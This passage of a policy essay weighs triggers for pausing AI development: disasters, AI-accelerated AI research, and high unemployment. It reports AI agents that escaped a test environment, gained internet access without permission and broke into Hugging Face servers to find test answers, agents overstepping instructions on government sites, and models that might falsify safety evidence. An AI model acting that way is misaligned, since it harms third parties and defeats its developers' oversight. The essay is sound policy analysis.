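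| Sweden | Three Mile Island | After a referendum in 1980, parliament planned to close all reactors by 2010 | Two reactors closed early, and parliament dropped the plan in 2010 |
| Italy | Chernobyl | Voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum | The last reactors closed in 1990 |
| Ukraine | Chernobyl | Parliament halted the building of new reactors in 1990 | Parliament lifted the halt in 1993, during an energy shortage |
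| France | Chernobyl | It kept building reactors | Nuclear power still supplies most of its electricity |
| Germany | Fukushima | It shut its oldest reactors and set an end date for the rest | The last reactors closed in April 2023 |
| Japan | Fukushima | Every reactor was offline by May 2012 | Lasting restarts began in 2015, under stricter rules |
| China | Fukushima | It stopped approving new plants in March 2011 | Approvals resumed in October 2012, and it became the leading builder of reactors |

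Seven of the eight countries in the table stopped something or planned to, but the table overrepresents countries that reacted. Most of the roughly 30 countries with nuclear power in 2011 kept their reactors running.

The American and Chinese halts were the most similar to an AI pause, because existing plants kept operating while new ones were on hold. They show that a disaster can produce this kind of pause, even in a country with ambitious plans for the technology. Both ended in less than two years, once regulators had reviewed safety. A pause of that length would be long enough for someone who wants time to fix a known fault, but too short for someone who thinks making advanced AI safe will take decades.

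None of the three accidents led to a global halt. The main international response to Chernobyl was a pair of treaties, agreed within five months, under which countries would notify one another of nuclear accidents and help with emergencies. Each government decided for itself whether to keep its reactors, depending heavily on what other sources of power it had. A country can replace nuclear power by burning gas or importing electricity, but one that gives up frontier AI has no obvious substitute and may fear that a rival will use its own AI against it.

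### The European halt on genetically modified food

European opposition to genetically modified (GM) food shows that a pause can follow a disaster that the technology did not cause. In March 1996 the British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease. In 1999 Belgian authorities found dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in chicken feed. Neither scandal involved genetic modification, but both damaged trust in the officials who said GM food was safe.

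The European Union approved no new GM crops or foods from October 1998 to May 2004. In June 1999, weeks after the dioxin scandal broke, five governments formalized the halt by declaring they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and tracing. Approvals resumed once those rules were in force.

This case weakens the claim that people must trace a disaster to AI before it can lead to a pause. A scandal unrelated to AI could start one if it destroyed confidence in regulators or technology companies. But a law that triggered a halt after a GM disaster would not have worked here, because no such disaster had occurred. The halt was also limited to Europe. American farmers kept planting GM crops, and the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, which ruled largely in their favor in 2006. European consumers lost little by doing without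 GM food, which made the halt much easier to sustain than a pause in frontier AI would be.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest case so far involving AI was a near miss. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

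OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening:

- **26 May:** An agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed unauthorized access in late May.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue.
- **8 July:** After OpenAI had repaired the affected system, agents regained internet access.
- **11 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.
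- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion. It told the public the next day.

The decisive alert came 54 days after the first unauthorized access, 11 days after the agents regained access and eight days after the break-in. OpenAI has since calculated that its newer monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. But the company had misjudged the importance of two earlier signals, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The case is mixed evidence for the second premise, because the victim noticed an attack within days but only OpenAI established that its AI was responsible.

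### What OpenAI paused, and why

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding success at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run. It announced both measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Other research continued, and customers could keep using its products. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

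OpenAI had another reason to pause besides the break-in. It had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. That policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, whether or not any harm had occurred. Forlini wrote that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Some people in the industry instead credited *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of AI companies.

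The hold on the largest run outlasted the two-week pause. OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, but it did not specify how much evidence would be enough. The run was still on hold on 26 August, and no known announcement gives the date the hold ended. The hold did not stop OpenAI from releasing a stronger model, Astra, in early September, as the Ukrainian-language UNIAN's *OpenAI призупинила навчання новітніх ШІ-моделей через втрату контролю над ними* reports.

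Later that month a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI announced a second pause. At the time, the company was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

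This time OpenAI gave clearer grounds for resuming. It had used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, restricted internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. But the company set the test and judged the result itself. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for other flaws they had found in an earlier review.

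Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". The two companies' pauses show that a near miss can be enough to make a developer stop, but they lasted weeks and each company chose its own terms.

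### What governments did

Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would authorize the government to shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representative Jay Obernolte also cited the break-in to argue for more resources for the government's AI testing center (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*).

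In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models (Business Standard, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Sanders and Casar bill, announced the same week, went much further. Jacob Coxon's warnings on leaving Anthropic may have moved Congress more than the Hugging Face breach did. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that his warnings had jolted some lawmakers into paying attention.

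After a meeting in September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Trump refused to slow development, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes", the Los Angeles Times reported. Governments responded similarly to Chernobyl, agreeing to warn one another about accidents while each kept control of its own reactors. By mid-October Congress had passed no federal AI law.

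Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California sued in November, asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked for something closer to a pause, though it would apply only to OpenAI and not to its rivals. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that these states want courts to bar further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

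The governments' record is evidence against the fourth premise, but it isn't decisive, because the break-in was far less serious than the disasters supporters of this trigger have in mind. It suggests that after a major disaster, officials would have many responses ready other than a pause. A law passed beforehand could make a pause automatic, and would also avoid the months or years legislatures usually take to act. Italy closed its last reactors four years after Chernobyl, and AI could change radically in that time.

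### A disaster trigger in law

In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had drafted a bill with a related trigger. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

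Under the draft, independent evaluators would examine the developer and its models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model.

The government could act on a risk alone, without waiting for people to die. This avoids the main weakness of a disaster trigger, which is that humanity might not recover from the first disaster. But officials would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, which may be impossible if the danger is new or the model is hiding it.

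The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard that standard is to meet. To block the model, officials would have had to show that much worse harm was about to follow. They could hardly have gone to court in time to prevent the break-in, because OpenAI itself did not understand what its agents were doing until afterward. The draft would still require developers to report a model that broke out and gained access to outside systems, so Thezvi goes too far in objecting that an incident with no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage would trigger nothing.

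Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and pointed out that the thresholds come from California law. Thezvi replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

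The US government has already done something like that. In June 2026, before the break-in, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its two most advanced models. The suspension lasted from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The draft bill would bar every agency, officer or department other than Commerce from suspending a model, The News International reports, though Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers.

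A court order under the draft could cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. But each order would stop only one model, while the developer and other companies could keep training others. Cimino said Anthropic would explore ways for the government to adjust the pace of the whole industry, a power the draft does not include.

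## Pausing when AI greatly speeds up AI research

Some people would start a pause when AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, whether or not it has harmed anyone. The forum polls gave a "10x" speed-up as an example.

The worry is a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of AI research, so the next model arrives sooner. That model is more capable and takes over more of the research, so its successor arrives sooner still. Each round leaves people less time to check a model before it helps build the next one, as the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Safety research and government would fall behind, which Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call "adaptation lag" in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They also warn that a stolen or escaped model might keep improving outside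 its developer's control.

Progress may not keep accelerating even if AI helps build better AI. Improvements become harder to find as researchers make the easy ones, and experiments need computers that take time to build. If these obstacles grow as fast as AI's contribution, progress stays steady.

### Why automating most of the work may not be enough

The natural measure for this trigger is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress is than it would be with human researchers alone. It can stay low even when AI does most of the work. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 80% of the work ten times as fast. AI's part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast.

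This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of human work, so automating 80% speeds up the whole by at most 5 times. A multiplier of 10 requires automating at least 90% of the work, or about 95% if AI works 20 times as fast as people.

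The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a lab takes on different tasks when labor is cheap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without AI nobody would have done it. Such work makes a lab more productive but may do little to improve its next model.

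The formula also treats the human share as constant, but that share can shrink as models learn to do more, or grow, as when human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. The formula measures how quickly researchers finish their tasks, not how much better AI becomes as a result. That improvement also depends on computing power and how many good ideas remain.

### Anthropic's figures of June 2026

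When it was published, *When AI builds itself* contained the most detailed data any company had released on AI's role in the company's own research. None of its headline figures is a progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster research advances with AI's help.

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code in May 2026. That share could reach 100% without speeding up research much if writing code was never what held researchers back. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures lines of code without accounting for their quality.

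In March, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its best model with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

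AI can finish much longer tasks than it could a few years ago. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, its successor could complete tasks that take people 12 hours. But the length of these tasks doesn't show how much time AI saves. A model that finishes a week's work may save little time if people need days to check it. A lab with thousands of ten-minute tasks could benefit greatly from a model that can't do anything longer.

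Three experiments come closer to measuring research ability:

- **Speeding up training code.** Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
- **Running a research project.** A team of AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.
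- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked its models what they would have done. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

Some critics doubted Anthropic's warning that AI might soon improve itself, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The models were much better at pursuing a goal than at choosing one. An obvious objection is that people still have to decide which problems to study, and that this matters most. Anthropic replies that great insights are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

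Under Amdahl's law, the share of the work that humans still do limits the speed-up, as the objection implies. But Anthropic puts direction-setting at less than a tenth of the work, so the limit would be more than tenfold. Human judgment alone would therefore not keep the multiplier below the poll's threshold.

Anthropic published a broader measure in September. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the company estimated Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that more than 30,000 AI agents were working there at any one time. If Claude did its 26% instantly and did nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain is probably larger, because Claude also helps people with most of the remaining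 work.

### Thresholds that companies and researchers have set

Several AI companies have policies that name a level of automated AI research at which they would take further precautions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) sets a threshold that the company can cross in two ways. Its models could become able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Or Anthropic could observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", where AI's contribution to research is a plausible major cause and further acceleration seems likely. The baseline is the fastest rate Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.

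Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its training methods each year. Together, these have the same effect as using nine times as much compute. Two years at that rate are equivalent to 81 times as much compute, so a developer progressing twice as fast would reach that in one year.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets two levels for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, shown either by a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. According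 to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High system needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, set one threshold at AI progress roughly twice as fast as in 2020–2024 and another at full automation of the work of any Google team that improves AI. The company has since revised the framework.

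The thresholds in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) came from a workshop of 20 experts, and researchers at Chinese universities and Western safety groups helped write the paper. A lab reaches Threshold One when going without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers. AI agents reach Threshold Two if they could, within about a year, improve enough to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to improve that much with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training.

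Clymer and colleagues suggest indicators for both thresholds. For Threshold One, developers could track how much code AI writes, whether it can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how useful technical staff find it. For Threshold Two, they could also measure how fast training methods are improving, run controlled trials of how much AI helps employees, and track scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues propose no single number for Threshold Two, because nobody can reliably predict whether a self-improvement trend will continue.

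| Threshold | Speed or level of automation | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | More security, monitoring and outside review; a delay only in some cases |
| OpenAI, version 2, High | Each researcher has the equivalent of a skilled assistant | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Full automation, or progress at five times the 2024 speed | A halt until safeguards are ready |
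| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Progress at about twice the 2020–2024 speed, or full automation of a team | Stronger protection against theft |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold One | AI agents matter more than half the research staff | Understanding of how AI trains and tests models; detection of misused compute |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold Two | AI can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities | Disclosure to governments; very strong security |

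Of these, only OpenAI's Critical level would clearly trigger a pause. Clymer and colleagues describe their own thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Anthropic promises to delay development if it clearly leads the field, or if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Otherwise it may continue. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, from 2023, promised a pause whenever the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

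Anthropic has found its threshold hard to define. In February 2026 its policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the progress of AI itself. The July version also covers the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose human researchers alone would now progress at half their old speed, because the easy improvements are gone, and AI doubles that speed. AI's multiplier is then 2, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue, but a law that used the multiplier would.

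### How close the trigger is

The best evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR estimated that progress had about doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

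METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but did not explain why it lasted. 80,000 Hours reports that METR's best guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the speed of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times its old speed. The progress multiplier would then be 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

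That is a long way from 10. Yet staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Both numbers could be roughly right, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her argument has three steps:

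1. AI improves through better training methods and more compute. If compute grows no faster than before, training methods must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, doubling the speed of research with the same compute requires four times as much labor, and tripling it requires nine times as much.
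3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more labor. Cotra's rough estimate is about 10 times as much.

Tenfold labor here means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

The table uses the first two steps to calculate what higher multipliers would require in Anthropic's example, in which compute and training methods each contribute a factor of three per year. It leaves out the third step, so the real requirements would probably be greater. The last column comes from Amdahl's law and assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly.

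| Speed of overall AI progress | Speed of progress in training methods | Speed-up of researchers | Least share of their work that AI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 89% |
| 5 times | 9 times | 81 times | 99% |
| 10 times | 19 times | 361 times | 99.7% |

The poll's "10x" could mean that researchers work ten times as fast or that AI progresses ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff believe they have already reached the first. The second would require almost complete automation of research, and perhaps more compute. The poll's wording, "the progress on AI", fits the second meaning better, but a voter could easily have had the first in mind.

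Anthropic's own threshold of 2 is much closer. In August the company did not believe it had reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

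### Whether anyone can measure it

Nobody can observe how fast today's researchers would progress without AI, so investigators have to estimate the multiplier from test scores, surveys and interviews. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 rules out a multiplier above 10 at Anthropic but leaves open whether it has passed 2.

The estimates have also changed quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that an estimate of at least 1.5 appeared about six weeks before METR's report, followed by one of 1.7 and then METR's 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People could have missed the change without being careless, because scores for public models alone could suggest a single jump and no lasting acceleration. The faster trend became clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models were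 added.

A law could address the uncertainty by specifying who has to prove what. METR's estimate would not start a pause if the government had to show that the multiplier was above 2, but it would if the developer had to show that the multiplier was below 2. The second rule is safer but would cause more false alarms. A company facing a pause would also have reasons to leave its best models out of the tests or encourage its staff to give low estimates.

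Measurement also takes time, and the higher the multiplier, the further AI research advances in that time. During an 11-week investigation, a developer with a multiplier of 2 makes as much progress as human researchers would in 22 weeks, and one with a multiplier of 10 makes more than two years' worth. Continuous monitoring would shorten the delay, but a trend in test scores still only becomes visible after several new models.

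### Whether outsiders would find out

The acceleration at Anthropic began around October 2025, but METR's findings appeared more than a year later. METR saw the evidence only because Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers.

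This reason for secrecy will persist, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up research often reveals how it does so, and competitors could copy the method. Regulators could see such evidence in confidence, as they do with other trade secrets, but the public and other governments would have to trust the regulators' judgment. A country considering a pause would therefore have good reason to want its own inspectors.

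METR's figures also cover only one company. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher, which it aims to build by March 2028. But no independent group has published a comparable estimate for OpenAI, Google or any Chinese developer. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to its employees'. That would help the public learn about Anthropic's multiplier, but a developer that wanted to hide its own could refuse to give such access.

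### Whether 10 would be too late

AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of it, a possibility METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking in an earlier risk report. This strengthens the case for a speed trigger, because such a trigger could start a pause while people still directed the work. Anthropic is roughly at this stage now, with people in charge and mostly using AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that AI working by itself would soon contribute more.

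How much warning a given multiplier provides depends on how fast the multiplier grows. Suppose that AI has doubled the speed of AI research, and that this multiplier doubles again after each further year's worth of human-only progress. The first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. The multiplier passes 10 during the tenth month, and all later doublings would happen in the remaining weeks of the first year. A pause at 10 would begin at most three months before progress became too fast to follow, compared with a year for a pause at 2.

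If good ideas become harder to find, so that each doubling requires twice as much progress as the previous one, each doubling takes six months. The multiplier then takes more than a year to pass 10 and doesn't shoot up afterward, so waiting for it to reach 10 is much less dangerous.

Nobody knows which case is more realistic. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic considers three futures: the trend stalls, AI does more and more of the research while people set its direction, or AI builds its own successors. It thinks the evidence points to the second and that a stall is unlikely. Shortages of chips or electricity could still slow progress in all three.

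The multiplier is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a very fast but trustworthy AI might be less dangerous than a slower one that deceived its developer. An AI model trying to influence its successor could tamper with training data or falsify a safety test at a multiplier of 2 as well as at 10. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, AI systems may have manipulated the evidence. That could include the evidence for the multiplier.

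Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different standard in September. "Scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety," he wrote, according to Business Today's *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*. Under such a rule, developers would pause when they could no longer show that their systems were safe, however much AI was speeding up research. The speedup could still serve as a warning that they need to provide evidence of safety sooner. A trigger at a twofold speedup suits this purpose better than one at tenfold, because it leaves more time to gather the evidence and to act if it is missing.

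### If a threshold has already been passed

Anthropic has probably passed Threshold One. If its staff were right in March that AI made them four times as productive, going without AI would have cut their output by three-quarters, while laying off half of them would have cut it by about half. Any true gain above a factor of two would be enough to pass the threshold. So the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues recommended should already be in place, including tools that detect AI agents misusing compute. The researchers had warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take over two years to prepare.

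If Anthropic has also passed its own threshold, its policy calls for full records of its AI development, stronger security and an outside review, but not necessarily a delay. Someone who promised to support a pause at a multiplier of 2 may in effect be committed to supporting one now, because the evidence is so close to that trigger. Someone who chose 10 can still wait, unless they meant a multiplier on researchers' productivity.

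A law would have to specify whose multiplier counts. If it stopped only the developer that crossed the threshold, others could continue until they crossed it too. If it stopped every developer once one crossed the threshold, companies far behind the leader would have to pause because of research they had no part in.

The pause would also need to cover more than the training of new frontier models, because people could still use existing models to find better training methods. If those methods continued to improve at three times the normal speed, as in the table's first row, a one-year pause would produce three years' worth of improvements. In Anthropic's example, that would make the first training run after the pause 27 times as efficient, even with no new chips. Limiting experiments too would reduce this jump, but inspectors would find small experiments much harder to detect than large training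 runs.

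## Pausing when unemployment is high

Some people would pause AI development if it put large numbers of people out of work, even if AI had caused no disaster and was not yet speeding up its own development. The forum polls gave "say >20%" as a possible unemployment threshold. LessWrong voters liked this trigger less than the other two. A law would need to specify which unemployment rate counts, in which country, how long it must last, and whether AI must be the cause.

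### What 20% unemployment would mean

In the United States, the obvious measure is the official unemployment rate, which comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), people count as unemployed if they did no work in the survey week, were available for work and had looked for a job in the past four weeks. Laid-off workers who expect their employer to recall them count even if they haven't looked. The rate is *U*/(*E* + *U*), where *U* is the number of unemployed people, *E* is the number with jobs and *E* + *U* is the labor force.

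In November 2026, about 6.9 million people in the US were unemployed in a labor force of 170.5 million, a rate of 4.0%, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. If the labor force stayed the same size, a rate of 20% would mean about 34 million unemployed, 27 million more than in November.

The United States has had unemployment that high only in the Great Depression. The best-known estimates put the rate at about 25% in 1933 and above 20% from 1932 to 1935. Those figures include people in government work programs, who would count as employed in today's survey. On today's definition, the rate had probably fallen below 20% by 1934. A government could therefore bring the rate back under the threshold by hiring unemployed people, even if private employers created no jobs.

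In April 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdowns, the official US unemployment rate reached 14.8%. Interviewers had recorded many laid-off workers as employed but absent from work, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that counting them as unemployed would have raised the rate to just under 20%. By August, the official rate had fallen to 8.4%. A rule that paused AI based on a single month's rate could have come close to taking effect because of the pandemic.

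Averaging over several months would prevent some false alarms. The Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm, signals a recession when the average unemployment rate of the last three months is at least half a percentage point above the lowest such average of the previous 12 months. It still gave a false alarm in mid-2024 (Fortune, 2025). A rule that unemployment must stay above 20% for two quarters would have been triggered during the Depression but not in the spring of 2020.

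The choice of country matters just as much. Unemployment in Greece and Spain passed 25% in 2013, after a financial crisis, and South Africa's rate has been above 20% for many years. If high unemployment in any one country were enough to trigger a pause, the condition would already have been met for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Whom the official rate misses

AI could do great harm to workers without raising the official unemployment rate to 20%, because people who stop looking for work leave the labor force and no longer count as unemployed. If 27 million people lost their jobs and a third of them stopped looking, the rate would be only about 15.5%.

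The unemployment rate also doesn't measure lost hours or lower pay. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed, including a translator whose work has shrunk from 40 hours a week to five. In November, 4.5 million people worked part-time because their hours had been cut or they couldn't find full-time work, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs*.

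Graduates who can't find a job count as unemployed as long as they keep looking. In October the survey found 778,000 unemployed people seeking their first job. The survey doesn't count graduates as unemployed if they stay at university, stop looking or take a few shifts in a café.

The unemployment rate can be misleading on its own. In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0% as 178,000 people left the labor force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Economists pointed to retirements and tighter immigration, and the number of people outside the labor force who wanted a job fell by 547,000, so the departures are not a sign that AI was driving people to give up looking for work.

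A trigger could use a broader measure than the official unemployment rate. Adding the 5.5 million people who want a job but don't count as unemployed, and the 4.5 million who want more hours, raises the November rate from 4.0% to about 9.6%. The broader rate would reach 20% if 18 million more people lacked enough work, compared with 27 million for the official rate. It would capture more of the harm, but it would also start higher in every ordinary recession.

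### The case for a jobs trigger

People can recognize losing a job as a harm without accepting any theory about superintelligence. Nearly 80% of Americans in an autumn poll said it was extremely or very important to protect workers as AI spreads, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. A government would probably get more public support for pausing AI at 20% unemployment than for pausing it over a laboratory's test results.

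Unemployment is also easier to measure than the other two triggers. An official body publishes the rate every month, using an existing method. By contrast, METR needed 11 weeks and Anthropic's permission to estimate how much AI was speeding up research at one company.

The official unemployment figure is not fully reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no household data for October 2025 because a government shutdown prevented the survey. President Trump dismissed the bureau's head in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and a government that wanted to avoid a pause would have another reason to interfere. A law could name a substitute measure for missing months and protect the statisticians from dismissal.

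The main argument for pausing when unemployment is high is that slower change leaves fewer people out of work at once. Suppose AI eliminates five million jobs a year and each displaced worker takes two years to find another job. About ten million people would then be out of work at any time. If AI eliminated the same jobs at half the speed, about five million would be. Workers would also have more time to retrain, and schools more time to change what they teach.

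A pause can help people find replacement jobs only if new jobs eventually appear. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei considered it quite possible that AI would cause lasting job loss whatever governments and companies did, because it broadly replicates human thinking. In that case, a pause would delay the loss and could give a country time to decide how people should live when there is less paid work.

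### What AI has done to jobs so far

The official unemployment rate shows no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI. It was 4.0% in November 2026, half a point lower than a year earlier. The strongest evidence of harm concerns young people in a limited set of occupations.

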